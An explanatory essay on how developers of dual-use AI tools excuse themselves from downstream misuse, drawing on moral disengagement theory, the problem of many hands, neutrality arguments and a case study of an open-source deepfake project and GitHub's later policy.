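# How developers of dual-use AI tools distance themselves from downstream harm

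## What it means to distance oneself from misuse

People who develop artificial intelligence (AI) often know that others could use their work to do harm, and many of them regard that harm as someone else's to prevent. Distancing is any way of thinking, speaking or organising work that makes misuse seem not to be the developer's concern. *Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from one of 40 interviews with people who build predictive software for American health care. The developer thought that everything depended on the users' motives and intentions, and said that "as producers of analytics, we intend them to be used for general good". Distancing can rest on sound reasoning. A shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives is usually right to think that stabbings are not the shop's fault, but it is hard to tell when an AI developer is in the same position.

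A tool is dual-use when people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Export-control lawyers reserve the term for goods with both civilian and military uses, but here it also covers tools such as a model that writes persuasive letters, which can help a charity or a swindler. Downstream means later in the chain from research to use, and outside the original developer's control. For example, a university group publishes a method, a volunteer turns it into a free software library, a company builds the library into a product, and a police force or a jealous husband buys the product.

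*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), a study of people who make face-swapping software, distinguishes implementation harm from use harm. Implementation harm comes from a fault in the system that better code or data could fix, while use harm comes from a system that works as built. One of the health-care developers worried that genetic data might reach the underwriters who assess risk for insurers, which shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a model predicts disease from genes but fails for some ethnic groups because the training data contained few of their members. That is implementation harm, and more data may fix it. If an insurer uses the same model to turn away people it correctly expects to fall ill, that is use harm, and making the model more accurate makes the harm worse.

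In the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *Building creative restrictions to curb AI abuse*, David Gray Widder described a continuum between implementation harms and use harms. He said that open source allows more scrutiny of implementation harms but less accountability for use harms. An algorithm used to decide insurance claims belongs somewhere in the middle. One developer told Nichol and colleagues that the person who tunes it must decide whether it should err towards paying or refusing, and that the client rarely understands the choice. A wrongly refused claim is an error, but it also results from someone's choice about how many such errors to accept. Still, the two ends of the continuum differ enough that a team can work hard on accuracy and bias, take justified pride in that work, and never think about use harms.

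### Bandura's eight mechanisms

The psychologist Albert Bandura gave the best-known account of how people with ordinary consciences contribute to harm without much discomfort. He argued that people enforce their moral standards on themselves through guilt and self-reproach, but can stop doing so for particular conduct while keeping the standards. He called this moral disengagement. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes several points at which it can happen. A person can link the harmful act to a worthy purpose, obscure their own part in it, misrepresent or ignore its effects, or vilify the victims. The full theory has eight mechanisms. In the table, the examples with a participant number paraphrase remarks from the health-care interviews, and the rest are hypothetical.

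| Mechanism | What the person does | Example from AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the conduct as serving a worthy end | A developer concedes that machine learning often penalises minorities, but wants to carry on because medicine has so much to gain (Participant 15). |
| Euphemistic labelling | Describes a harmful activity in neutral or technical words | A team files reports of stalking with its location tool under "unexpected user behaviour". |
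| Advantageous comparison | Sets the conduct beside something worse | A developer finds a doctor's gut decision scarier than a computer's projection (Participant 16). |
| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes his or her own contribution to someone else | A developer says that the software only points, and that the clinician decides whom to treat (Participant 9). |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads responsibility over so many people that no one feels it | An engineer reasons that two hundred people worked on the model and that none of them made it dangerous. |
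| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Plays the effects down or avoids learning of them | A developer asks who would care about a leaked diagnosis, a couple of conditions aside (Participant 20). |
| Dehumanisation | Treats the victims as less than full persons | A team that builds fraud detection speaks of families who wrongly lose their benefits only as "noise". |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible | A maker of image software tells a woman whose face appears in fake pornography that she should not have posted photographs. |

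Bandura and colleagues measured the mechanisms with a questionnaire for children aged 10 to 15. It has 32 statements, four for each mechanism. Agreeing that slapping and shoving is just a way of joking, for example, counts towards the score for euphemistic labelling. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's version for students, the *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement Scale*, has three possible answers, from 1 for "disagree" to 3 for "agree", so the total for each mechanism's four statements ranges from 4 to 12. Students rate statements such as that a small part in a group's wrongdoing deserves no blame (diffusion) and that cheating students are not at fault if the professor lets cheating pass (displacement).

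A high score shows that a person accepts a certain kind of excuse, not that the excuse is bad. One displacement item is the statement that people under pressure deserve no blame for what they do, which a court would accept in some circumstances. Nor does a high score show that a person has switched off a standard they hold, since someone who had never thought the conduct wrong would give the same answers.

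These limits also apply to research on developers. Nichol and colleagues found eight kinds of distancing statement in their interviews, though not the same eight as Bandura's. Four minimise the risk, for instance by attributing it to other people's AI. The other four minimise the developer's responsibility by pointing to the clinician, the user, the regulator or the limits of the job. The developers made these statements while discussing benefits and harms, without being asked directly about responsibility. Nichol and colleagues say they make no claim about what the developers were thinking. They report only that the remarks resemble Bandura's categories, which is all that interviews of this kind can establish.

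Some of the remarks may also be true. Participant 16 compared software with unaided doctors, and a clinical trial could test whether the software does better. Participant 15 judged that the benefits outweigh the risks, which is hardly a denial of responsibility. Classifying such statements as moral disengagement suggests how a person might stay comfortable, but it doesn't show whether they have reason to be. The interviews also don't support the idea that developers as a class lack a conscience. About 70 per cent of the 40 participants said something that showed moral engagement, and hardly any of them also distanced themselves. However, few described doing anything to prevent the harms they recognised.

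There is some experimental evidence for displacement among people in the position of AI users. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment on people who delegate a decision with moral consequences. The results suggest that they shed guilt more easily when they delegate to a machine than when they delegate to another person. The experiment does not show how developers feel, but together with the health-care interviews it suggests that developers may leave the decision to clinicians, who may in turn feel less guilty because a machine took part in it.

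### The problem of many hands and four excuses

Even if every developer were conscientious, outsiders would still find it hard to say who should be held responsible for what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes a backward-looking version, in which something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible, from a forward-looking version, in which people need to act together to achieve something. Misuse of AI raises both, since people look for someone to blame when an abuse comes to light, and somebody has to take responsibility for preventing it in the first place.

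Diffusion of responsibility is a state of mind, whereas the problem of many hands is a difficulty in assigning blame. Either can occur without the other. Every member of a team may feel guilty even though nobody outside it can work out how much each is to blame. An engineer who wrote the offending code alone, with their name on every line, may still feel that "the team" did it.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem of assigning responsibility among many contributors into computing in the 1990s. On a strict view, people are responsible for a harm only if they caused it and intended it, and almost nobody in a large software project meets both conditions. *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2019) explains that Nissenbaum loosened both. A person's conduct need only be one significant causal factor among others. Carelessness,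 recklessness or negligence can stand in for intention, so developers can't easily use ignorance of the consequences as an excuse for not investigating them. Each of a hundred contributors can then bear some responsibility, in proportion to what they did.

The Dutch child benefit scandal, which brought down a government, shows how completely developers can escape public attention. Tricia Griffin, a lecturer in AI ethics who interviewed more than 40 high-level AI developers for a doctoral thesis, discusses the scandal in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*. According to Griffin, somebody set an algorithm's parameters so that it rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud, but the national debate never included that person. Griffin thinks that legal liability should rest with the companies that deploy such systems or with their chief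 executives, but that developers should still have to account for their choices. They can easily avoid doing so because of "the plausible deniability of only having contributed a small piece of the system".

In *Excuses, excuses*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) take four excuses associated with the problem of many hands from Thompson and Nissenbaum and compare them with existing studies of AI developers. The excuses are intention, ignorance, compulsion and inevitability. The article replies to each, though some replies are better than others. A Devdiscourse news summary, *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*, briefly sets out the replies.

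The appeal to intention, used in the opening example, holds that developers are responsible only for the uses they intended. Griffin and colleagues reply that anyone who foresees misuse has a duty at least to design against it. Their reply seems right as far as it goes. Intention affects how much blame a person deserves, which is why the law distinguishes murder from manslaughter, but manslaughter is still a crime.

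Ignorance is a harder defence to assess. The reply is that developers select, organise and refine the data, and so are in the best position to anticipate misuse. Knowing the data helps them predict implementation harm, because gaps in the data cause many of the faults, but it helps much less in predicting who will download the model and what they will want from it. Philosophers sometimes blur this distinction between implementation harm and misuse too. *Mele's Digital Zygote* sets out an argument that developers are negligent if they fail to prevent foreseeable bad decisions by a neural network, then objects that such networks seem to make foresight impossible. That objection concerns what the network will do. The motives of stalkers and swindlers are well known, so a developer who cannot predict a single output may still be able to predict the misuse. The article also mentions that if the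 field had accepted standards for training and testing, a developer who ignored them would be at fault regardless of what he or she had foreseen.

The excuse that an employer required the work has real force for some people. Griffin describes their options as quitting, deliberately doing the job badly, or blowing the whistle, which often ends a career. But the excuse covers only what the employer actually required. Griffin and colleagues note that developers keep discretion over parameters and thresholds, and the developer of the claims algorithm made the same point from experience: "I would rather that people have their claims paid than denied".

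People use inevitability to make two different claims, which need separate answers. The Devdiscourse summary describes the excuse that bias or unemployment is an unavoidable by-product of progress. The reply is that an unavoidable harm calls for more effort to soften it. The more common argument in open-source communities is that abstaining is pointless because someone else would build the same thing. A call for mitigation does not answer that argument, whose strength depends on how much one developer's abstention would delay or reduce the harm.

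### Three readings of neutrality

Another defence, the neutrality claim, is that a tool has no moral character and only its use can be right or wrong. This would make all four excuses unnecessary. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer who speaks on the ethics of technology, lists it as the "Tech is Just a Hammer" argument. People who make it may mean that tools have no intentions, that tools do not influence what people do with them, or that makers bear no responsibility for use. Hardly anyone disputes that hammers lack intentions, and much of the argument's appeal comes from treating this as if it proved the other two claims.

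Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, pointed out that a speed bump slows cars even though it has no intentions. Drivers who would ignore a sign or a plea to think of the children slow down to protect their suspension, so the engineers have used concrete to do a job that a police officer might have done. Latour also rejected both the slogan that guns kill people and the slogan that people kill people. Someone who wanted only to frighten an enemy may end up shooting if they have a gun, so the gun has changed what the person intends to do.

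The political theorist Langdon Winner made a broader version of this point in the essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Its most famous example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them. Later historians disputed the story, partly because parkway rules barred buses anyway. Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is more relevant here. University researchers in California developed a machine too expensive for small farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. The machine favoured large growers whatever its designers intended.

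Joseph Pitt, a philosopher who defends neutrality, replied that values belong to people. He asked where a critic would point to find the value in a drawing of one of Moses's overpasses, and whose values a design would contain if hundreds of people had worked on it. This is a fair objection to the claim that objects literally contain values, but it doesn't show that objects have no influence, since a speed bump slows cars whether or not it contains a value.

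Pitt's view also doesn't excuse makers as fully as they might hope. If only people have values and make decisions, designers are among those people. Responsibility depends on what a person did and knew, so someone can be responsible even when the tool involved influences nobody. Rope does not make anyone want to commit murder, but a shopkeeper does something terrible by selling it to a customer who has just said he plans to strangle his wife. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf note in *When AI Moves Downstream* that the "merely a tool" argument, applied generally, would clear every developer of every technology. One of their own examples is a program written to take over heart pacemakers without authorisation, and the argument would clear its developer too.

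A tool can also influence its users without its maker being to blame, which critics of neutrality sometimes forget. The maker may not have been able to foresee the influence. Anyone who blames the designers of the harvester would have to say what the designers knew about farm economics and what else they could have built.

### When a disclaimer is justified

A developer's disclaimer has to be judged by whether the developer could foresee the harm, whether it could reduce the harm, and whether its work added to the harm. The disclaimer is sound if all three answers are clearly no and an evasion if all three are clearly yes, but most real cases have a mix of answers.

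Wolf and colleagues offer the most developed method for such cases. They begin with a model by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which traces responsibility for a harmful outcome back through the network of people who produced it. The tracing stops at whatever those people took as given, including their tools. Wolf and colleagues call this the Fixed History model and accept it for some software. For other software, they propose a Chained History model, which traces responsibility back through the tool to the people who made it. Five features help decide between the two models: how close the software is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data are, how much the developer knows about or controls the future users, and whether the software has a general or special purpose.

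One analogy for closeness to the hardware is a company that sells paint and brushes. It deserves neither praise nor blame when one customer paints a welcome sign and another paints a racist threat. If one of its spray paints proved especially useful for large-scale graffiti, and the company did nothing to discourage that use, it would begin to deserve some blame. Someone who writes a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, is like the seller of plain paint. They know in general that criminals write programs, but a compiler cannot distinguish a criminal's code from anyone else's. The Facebook interface through which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained personal data for political campaigns is at the other extreme. It was far from the hardware and handled sensitive data, and Facebook knew too little about a business partner.

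Wolf and colleagues hold that a developer with more control over future users bears less responsibility for downstream harm. This seems to conflict with most accounts, which treat control as a reason to hold someone responsible. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, lists causal control among the standard conditions of moral responsibility, beside relevant knowledge and reasonable alternatives, and places most of the control with the company that deploys a system. Wolf and colleagues give an example that mostly resolves the conflict. A professor writes code that reproduces a recent hacking attack, to teach a class of security professionals. Taking care to keep the code within the class reduces both the danger and the professor's responsibility for later attacks, while posting it on an open website increases both. The professor is less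 responsible in the first case because they used the control they had. If they post the code, they cannot use the resulting lack of control as an excuse.

The same reasoning applies to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that open-source developers bear more ethical responsibility because they have less control over their users. That is perhaps too simple, since publication also lets outsiders find and fix faults. It is more defensible to say that developers owe more care before they release a model because they are about to give up control of it.

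Grodzinsky and colleagues find that, for AI in general, risk, data and lack of control over users all count towards the developer's responsibility, while the general-purpose nature of much AI counts against it. They call AI risky because it changes as it takes in new information. This describes Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post hate speech, but it fits a downloaded model less well. A downloaded model stays the same until someone retrains it, and its risk comes from the range of things it can already do. For large language models, Grodzinsky and colleagues favour holding the developer responsible, mainly because developers choose the training text and with it the biases. This argument is about implementation harm, so someone could accept it and still deny that developers are responsible when a fraudster uses the model to write convincing letters.

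The method also leaves out what would have happened without the developer's work. Risk, sensitive data and special purpose all bear on whether a developer could foresee harm, and control bears on whether they could reduce it. But someone who publishes the twentieth program for a task has added less than whoever published the first, and a sensible judgement has to take that into account. It need not fully excuse the later developer, since many people think it is wrong to join in a harmful enterprise even when their own contribution makes no difference.

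Developers can also predict less about a program's eventual users when it becomes part of a second program, and the second part of a third. Wolf and colleagues accept that very little responsibility may reach that far back. For such cases, Grodzinsky and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Trystan Goetze, who compares developers to parents whose grown children do wrong. The parents may feel shame, and owe some response, without being to blame. The comparison might fit a developer of general machine-learning software that is abused far down the chain, but not the developer of the pacemaker program, whose purpose made the harm easy to foresee.

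### What a public statement can show

All of this assumes that one knows what a developer thinks, but public statements are poor evidence of that. Negligence law depends heavily on whether a harm was foreseeable, so a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason not to say that it foresaw the harm. Volunteers have some reason for caution too. Open-source licences commonly disclaim liability, but Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that tort law should apply to donated code as it does to donated food, because at common law the charitable nature of a gift made no difference to the donor's liability. If courts came to agree, a maintainer's frank remark in a public forum could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A licence or disclaimer may therefore reflect only a legal position. Grodzinsky and colleagues point out that a licence may discourage any legal link between the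 original developers and later ones, but a strong ethical link can remain.

Such statements are weak evidence of what a developer feels. In 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the cause was a bug in an open-source library and that "we feel awful about this". Grodzinsky and colleagues infer that Altman felt awful but not responsible. The message does not support that inference. Messages about faults usually give a technical cause, and Altman knew that customers, regulators and possibly lawyers would read this one, so he may have felt entirely responsible, or may not have felt awful.

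Anonymous interviews, like those with the health-care developers, remove much of the legal motive for distancing, although people still want to look good to the interviewer. Developers' conduct is usually a better guide than their statements to whether they accept responsibility. A developer who quietly adds a safeguard after reports of abuse has taken on some responsibility, even if the licence disclaims it. Stating good intentions does not undo a developer's choice to remove a working safeguard.

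## An open-source face-swapping project and its makers' reasons

A deepfake is a video or image in which software has put one person's face on another person's body. An anonymous Reddit user published the first widely available program for making them, and volunteers built on that code to create several open-source projects, which anyone may read, copy and change. Widder and colleagues studied one of these projects, which they do not name, to learn how its makers reasoned about misuse.

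No company backed the project. Its first leader copied the Reddit code to GitHub, a site where developers store and share software, and later leaders rewrote the code. They also ran a chat server and a message board, where more than 500 people were often online at once. Widder interviewed eleven members of this community, most for about an hour. Some wrote or tested the code, some moderated the forums, and others used the software as a hobby or for a living. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe.

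The interviewees were probably more scrupulous than deepfake makers in general. Widder approached the project because it had taken a public stand on ethics, and its leaders helped word the invitation. Eleven interviews can show which reasons people in a community give, but not how common each reason is elsewhere.

The makers could foresee the harm. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 count by the firm Deeptrace, which found that 96 per cent of online deepfakes were pornography made without the consent of the person shown, nearly always a famous woman. On the project's GitHub page, the makers mentioned such uses and said they would not support them. So their reasons mostly concern whether they could have reduced the harm and whether their work added to it. Ehmke, in *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*, asks whether such reasons are "comforting fictions", though some of them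 have more merit than that.

### A licence that the leaders chose

The leaders released the program under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Like other free-software licences, it protects what the free software movement calls Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The GPL also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. One leader concluded, about uses he disliked, that "we can't do anything about that". Another participant said of the GPL that "there is no takesies-backsies".

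The leader who lamented this lack of control had helped to choose the licence, and so had helped to give up control himself, like the professor who posts attack code on an open website. Widder and colleagues point out that he did not mention his part in the decision and described the licence as an outside constraint. He was right that the decision was hard to undo, since changing the licence would have needed the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous.

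In his defence, hardly anyone in open source treats Freedom 0 as a choice. In its guide to choosing a licence, GitHub pointed only to licences that protect it, and warned that businesses and savvy developers would avoid a project without one. Licences that restrict use exist, but the community did not seriously consider them. A moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project", partly because it would lose free help. Losing that help would do real harm to the project, but that does not mean the leaders had no alternative.

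The GPL also restricts developers less than the participants tended to suppose. It lets other people remove a filter from the program, but the leaders can still include one in the version they distribute, and they don't have to answer anybody's questions. The leaders had discussed a filter that would recognise and block pornographic images, and a watermark that would mark each video as a deepfake. Many participants saw "no point" in either because any programmer could remove it. Some also objected on principle, and felt that forcing restrictions on people would mean invading their computers.

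One participant contrasted the project with commercial face-swapping services that run on the company's own servers. Those companies can check uploaded pictures for nudity before processing them, and customers cannot edit the code that does the checking. An open-source developer whose program runs on other people's machines cannot enforce such a check. Openness does help reduce implementation harm, though. A participant recalled a closed-source face-swapping app whose author had hidden software in it that used customers' computers to mine cryptocurrency, which is much harder to do when everyone can read the code.

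### Whether someone else would have built it

Many participants thought the technology would spread whatever they did, which is the usual form of the inevitability argument in open source. "This genie's out of the bottle", one said, and another spoke of "the steam engine that is progress". When discussing the likelihood that someone had used the project to try to influence an election, a leader said that anyone who had would have used another app if the project had not existed.

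Some invented numbers show what the argument needs. Suppose that a tool leads to 100 incidents of abuse a month for 24 months, or 2,400 in all. If its developer had abstained, someone else would have released an equivalent six months later with probability 0.8, and otherwise nobody would have done so at all. If the equivalent appears, abstaining prevents the 600 incidents of the first six months. If it never appears, abstaining prevents all 2,400. The expected number prevented is therefore

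0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 2,400 = 480 + 480 = 960,

or 40 per cent of the total. Participants said that stopping work would only "delay" the technology, as though a delay were worth nothing, but in this example delay accounts for half of the benefit.

More generally, if a substitute appears with probability *p* after a delay of *d* months, abstaining prevents a share of the harm equal to (1 − *p*) + *p* × *d*/24. This share is near zero only if a substitute is almost certain to appear and would do so almost immediately. The formula assumes that every abuser switches to the substitute and that the substitute does as much harm per month as the original. The next table varies these assumptions, again with invented figures.

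| What happens if the developer abstains | Incidents prevented | Share of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| An equivalent appears after six months with probability 0.8, otherwise never | 960 | 40% |
| An equivalent certainly appears after six months | 600 | 25% |
| An equivalent certainly appears after one month | 100 | 4% |
| An equivalent already exists and every abuser switches to it | 0 | 0% |
| An equivalent already exists, but one abuser in ten gives up | 240 | 10% |
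| An equivalent already exists and leads to 110 incidents a month | −240 | −10% |

The anonymous Reddit user who released the first program was perhaps in a position like that of the first row. The leaders whom Widder interviewed were closer to the last three, because by then their project had at least one strong open-source rival. The inevitability argument had considerable force for them, though how much depends on whether abusers would have switched to it. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast, Widder said that preventing even 10 per cent of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women concerned.

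A tool doesn't disappear when one volunteer leaves. One participant said he had known that this sort of thing would come about whether or not he took part. Widder replied in the podcast that most open-source projects are short of labour, so a volunteer who works on something else slows them down. Leaving would then make the software somewhat worse for a while, and the effect on harm may be small but isn't obviously zero.

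Developers who disclaim a tool's harms because someone else would have built it anyway can't reasonably take credit for its benefits. By the same reasoning, someone else would also have provided the satire, the art and the introduction to machine learning for which the project's leaders took credit.

There is some evidence on how readily abusers move. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, report that when Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, many members went to MrDeepFakes, a new site that combined pornography with a forum for people who made it. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 because it had lost "a critical service provider", according to its farewell notice, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal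 crime to publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other sites. To predict what each site's deepfake forum would have done without the new law and the closure, they used a mixture of other kinds of pornographic forum whose activity had matched the deepfake forum's until April 2025. One site's deepfake forum received about 737 more posts a week than predicted, and a request board on 4chan, an anonymous message site, received about 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 per cent were requests for fake explicit images of people who had not agreed to them, often wives, classmates or colleagues. On the third site, posts labelled "AI-generated" rose, while those labelled "Fakes" or "Celebrities"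 did not change significantly.

These results support the makers' view that people who lose one outlet find another, but less strongly than they appear to. AI image tools improved quickly during 2025, which could have raised deepfake posting above other pornography even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. On the first site, the rise began in March, before the vote. The data end in September 2025, when the law had hardly taken effect. Platforms' duty to remove reported images within 48 hours began only in May 2026. In June, federal authorities used the act to seize two deepfake sites, CFake.com and SOCFake.com, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026).

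More importantly, the closure removed a place to share deepfakes but didn't affect the software people already had. It is somewhat relevant to a developer deciding whether to delete a program that thousands of people already have, but has very little relevance to one who has yet to release it. A participant said of the project that if GitHub deleted the code, "everyone would have it still on their computer". That is a good reason to doubt that deletion would work, but also a reason to take more care before the first release.

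Finally, the developers of each project can truthfully say that others would carry on without them. If five projects are interchangeable, any one could stop with almost no effect, so all five continue, even though stopping together would have reduced the harm. Widder and colleagues observe that scattered volunteers, companies and governments would have to act at once, which makes the necessary political will feel impossible. The inevitability argument may therefore excuse one developer while also being a reason for a rule that applies to all of them.

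### Paint makers and sceptical viewers

Some participants compared themselves to people who sell paint and canvas, whom nobody blames for an offensive picture. Others asked whether anyone would blame Photoshop for a picture with a swapped face. Both comparisons rest on the neutrality claim and involve general-purpose products. Photoshop has many uses, while a face-swapping program only swaps faces. In 2019, most people who published the results had swapped a woman's face without her consent. A closer comparison would be the spray paint that proved especially useful for graffiti.

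Some participants believed, at least at times, that a tool's design affects how people use it. One said that people who want abusive pornography are not interested in how the software works and "just want the end result". He thought technical restrictions would stop many of them, though not the very good programmers. A minor contributor supposed that the leaders kept the program difficult on purpose to put off people with bad intentions. One leader, however, said he wanted to make an "impenetrable area of computer science" as accessible as he could.

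Several participants said that amateur deepfakes were too crude to do much damage, and one leader thought their poor quality made it clear that they were fake. But the leaders were working to improve the quality, so developers can't rely on this safeguard for long.

The most ambitious reason was that more deepfakes would be good for the public. A leader called this "inoculation" and said satirical deepfakes would teach people "not to just blindly believe what they see". A participant argued that if only a few wealthy experts had Photoshop, people would be far more easily fooled by a doctored photograph. This reasoning is plausible for political fakes and fraud, where the harm depends on deception. But even there, people who learn to distrust video will also distrust genuine recordings. One participant was frightened by the thought that video evidence might never be trustworthy again.

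The argument that scepticism protects people from deepfakes mostly fails for fake pornography. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, note that many tools stamp their output as fake, yet the women shown still suffer distress, damage to their reputations and further abuse. They quote a deepfake creator who thought a victim could avoid harm by saying "It's not me". They also cite a survey by the legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace, in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make people think them less wrong. A woman whose colleagues pass round a fake video of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake. Most of the deepfakes counted in 2019 were pornographic, so scepticism is a remedy for only a minority of them.

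### Refusing to help

The leaders thought they could not prevent misuse, but they tried to discourage it. They stated publicly that the software was for ethical uses, not for changing faces without consent or with the intention of hiding the change. They banned pornography from all their forums, and anyone who even discussed it on the chat server faced an immediate ban. The leaders often discussed individual cases in private before banning someone.

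The project's leaders placed the most emphasis on refusing technical support. Face-swapping software took patience to install and skill to use well, so advice was valuable. The leaders could withhold it without breaking the licence. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you", one explained. The ban covered all pornography, although some leaders had no objection to consensual pornography. One did not want to spend time working out whether the person in somebody's video was a willing wife or a neighbour's child.

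The same leader recognised that the refusal had an obvious limit, because people who make abusive videos do not tell the volunteers who help them. But when the program crashed, it produced a log of its activity, and one leader reported that such logs had sometimes revealed pornographic use. "I try not to read what those are", he said, "because they're not important for what I'm doing". He granted that one could argue for banning the people concerned, but he wanted to make the software better and the logs helped him do it.

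The leader's reasoning resembles what Bandura called disregard of consequences. He was right that he could not stop these people, since banning them from the forum would have left the program on their computers. But that does not justify what he did with the logs. When he fixed the fault that had interrupted someone's pornographic video, he gave that person the technical support that the project had a policy of refusing. He could have banned the user and still fixed the fault for everyone else. The ban would have been a small gesture, but no smaller than the other bans the leaders thought worth making.

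Outside pressure prompted part of the policy. After news reports linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub required users to log in to see it, and Discord banned some members. One leader said the public statements were a response to the delisting and the login requirement. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads, and adopted a code of conduct as a condition of lifting the login requirement. Another leader instead remembered the statement as something they all happened to agree on.

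Both accounts may be accurate, since the developers could have held the principle for years and written it down only when Google delisted them. But they also cared about their reputation. One leader said he would not feel particularly bad if someone used the software for a purpose he disagreed with, because he was not naïve, but that it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached. Someone with that motive has more reason to act against abuse that outsiders can see than against abuse that shows up only in a private crash log.

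Widder and colleagues report that refusing support had "clear effects", but their evidence is that users of the software took the norms seriously and thought the developers were doing all they could. Nobody counted abusive videos before and after to see whether abuse fell. Ding and Suresh are more critical of FaceSwap, an open-source program, because its public code repository declares a "zero-tolerance" policy on sexual content but no real technical barrier enforces it.

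### The reply about unmoderated copies

The leaders had another reason for not building restrictions into the program. Anyone can fork an open-source project, meaning copy it and develop the copy separately. One leader predicted that if he added filters, someone would fork the code without them and "everyone would start using the fork". Users would then leave a community with rules and moderators for one with neither, so he described adding filters as "shooting yourself in the foot". This corresponds to the bottom row of the table above, where the restriction makes matters worse.

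Some past cases supported his view. Participants recalled that when GitHub took down a program popular with music pirates, copies spread widely. In 2019 GitHub also removed code for DeepNude, an app that produced fake nudes from photographs of women, and the Daily Dot reported that versions continued to spread elsewhere. Similarly, a single capable programmer can remove a filter and publish the result.

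Still, for the fork to succeed, somebody has to maintain it as the original improves, and the abusers have to find it. Widder compared a built-in restriction to a speed bump, which slows traffic without closing the road. It's also unclear why everyone would leave. People who make satire or film effects would have no reason to abandon the better-maintained version unless the filter kept rejecting innocent pictures. If the abusers alone left, the community would lose only the members it was already trying to ban.

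The same objection applies to the steps the leaders did take. Someone refused help in their forum could go to a rival project that offered it, just as someone blocked by a filter could go to a fork. The leaders banned people despite that risk because they thought even partial discouragement was worth something. They would need a reason to think filters are different, and experimenting with one would have been the way to find it. Widder and colleagues suggest that researchers study how long such restrictions last and what they achieve.

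### GitHub's rules since the study

The leaders complained of unfairness because a rival's GitHub page linked directly to a pornographic site and to that site's forum for technical help, yet the rival had apparently not been treated the same way. The description fits DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program whose page sent users to MrDeepFakes for support. Widder and colleagues saw no clear violation of GitHub's rules by the project they studied, and recommended that platforms publish policies on downstream use and enforce them consistently.

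In April 2024, GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* proposed banning any project whose purpose is to make non-consensual intimate images or disinformation with synthetic media, and any project that encourages or even hints at such use. GitHub modelled the rule on its malware policy, which bans code that people are using in attacks but allows dual-use code for security research. It argued that publishing code always has some educational value, which is lost when the code is removed.

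The public discussion in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* raised many of the same points as Widder's participants. One commenter asked whether GitHub would ban kitchen knives. Another asked about Stable Diffusion, a general image model that people commonly use to make deepfakes. A GitHub employee answered that general-purpose tools were exempt, which the commenter thought would make the rule largely ineffective. The employee argued that the rule would "limit the availability of tools configured for harm to a mass audience". GitHub was relying on Widder's idea of a speed bump and did not claim that the rule would stop determined programmers from finding the code.

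DeepFaceLab's developer, who posts as iperov, joined in to say that GitHub had threatened to remove his repository within three days. GitHub's support staff wanted him to delete the links to MrDeepFakes. He protested that they led only to the forum, and warned that he would keep his next face-swapping method for "VIP customers", leaving researchers nothing to train deepfake detectors on. GitHub replied that it wanted the research to stay public and was asking only for a few changes. As when the leaders in Widder's study refused to help people make pornography, the dispute was about technical support, because GitHub was asking iperov to stop sending users to a pornographic site for help.

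The rule took effect after 30 days of comment. In *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, credits its supporters and announces that GitHub had removed DeepFaceLab and other repositories. If GitHub did remove DeepFaceLab, the removal did not last, because the repository was online in May 2025. It had been closed to changes since November 2024, but anyone could still copy the code. The group's claim to have caused the new policy is also uncertain, since it rests on timing and GitHub never answered the group's emails. GitHub's stated reasons for the policy were the coming elections, several prominent abuse cases and a wave of proposed laws.

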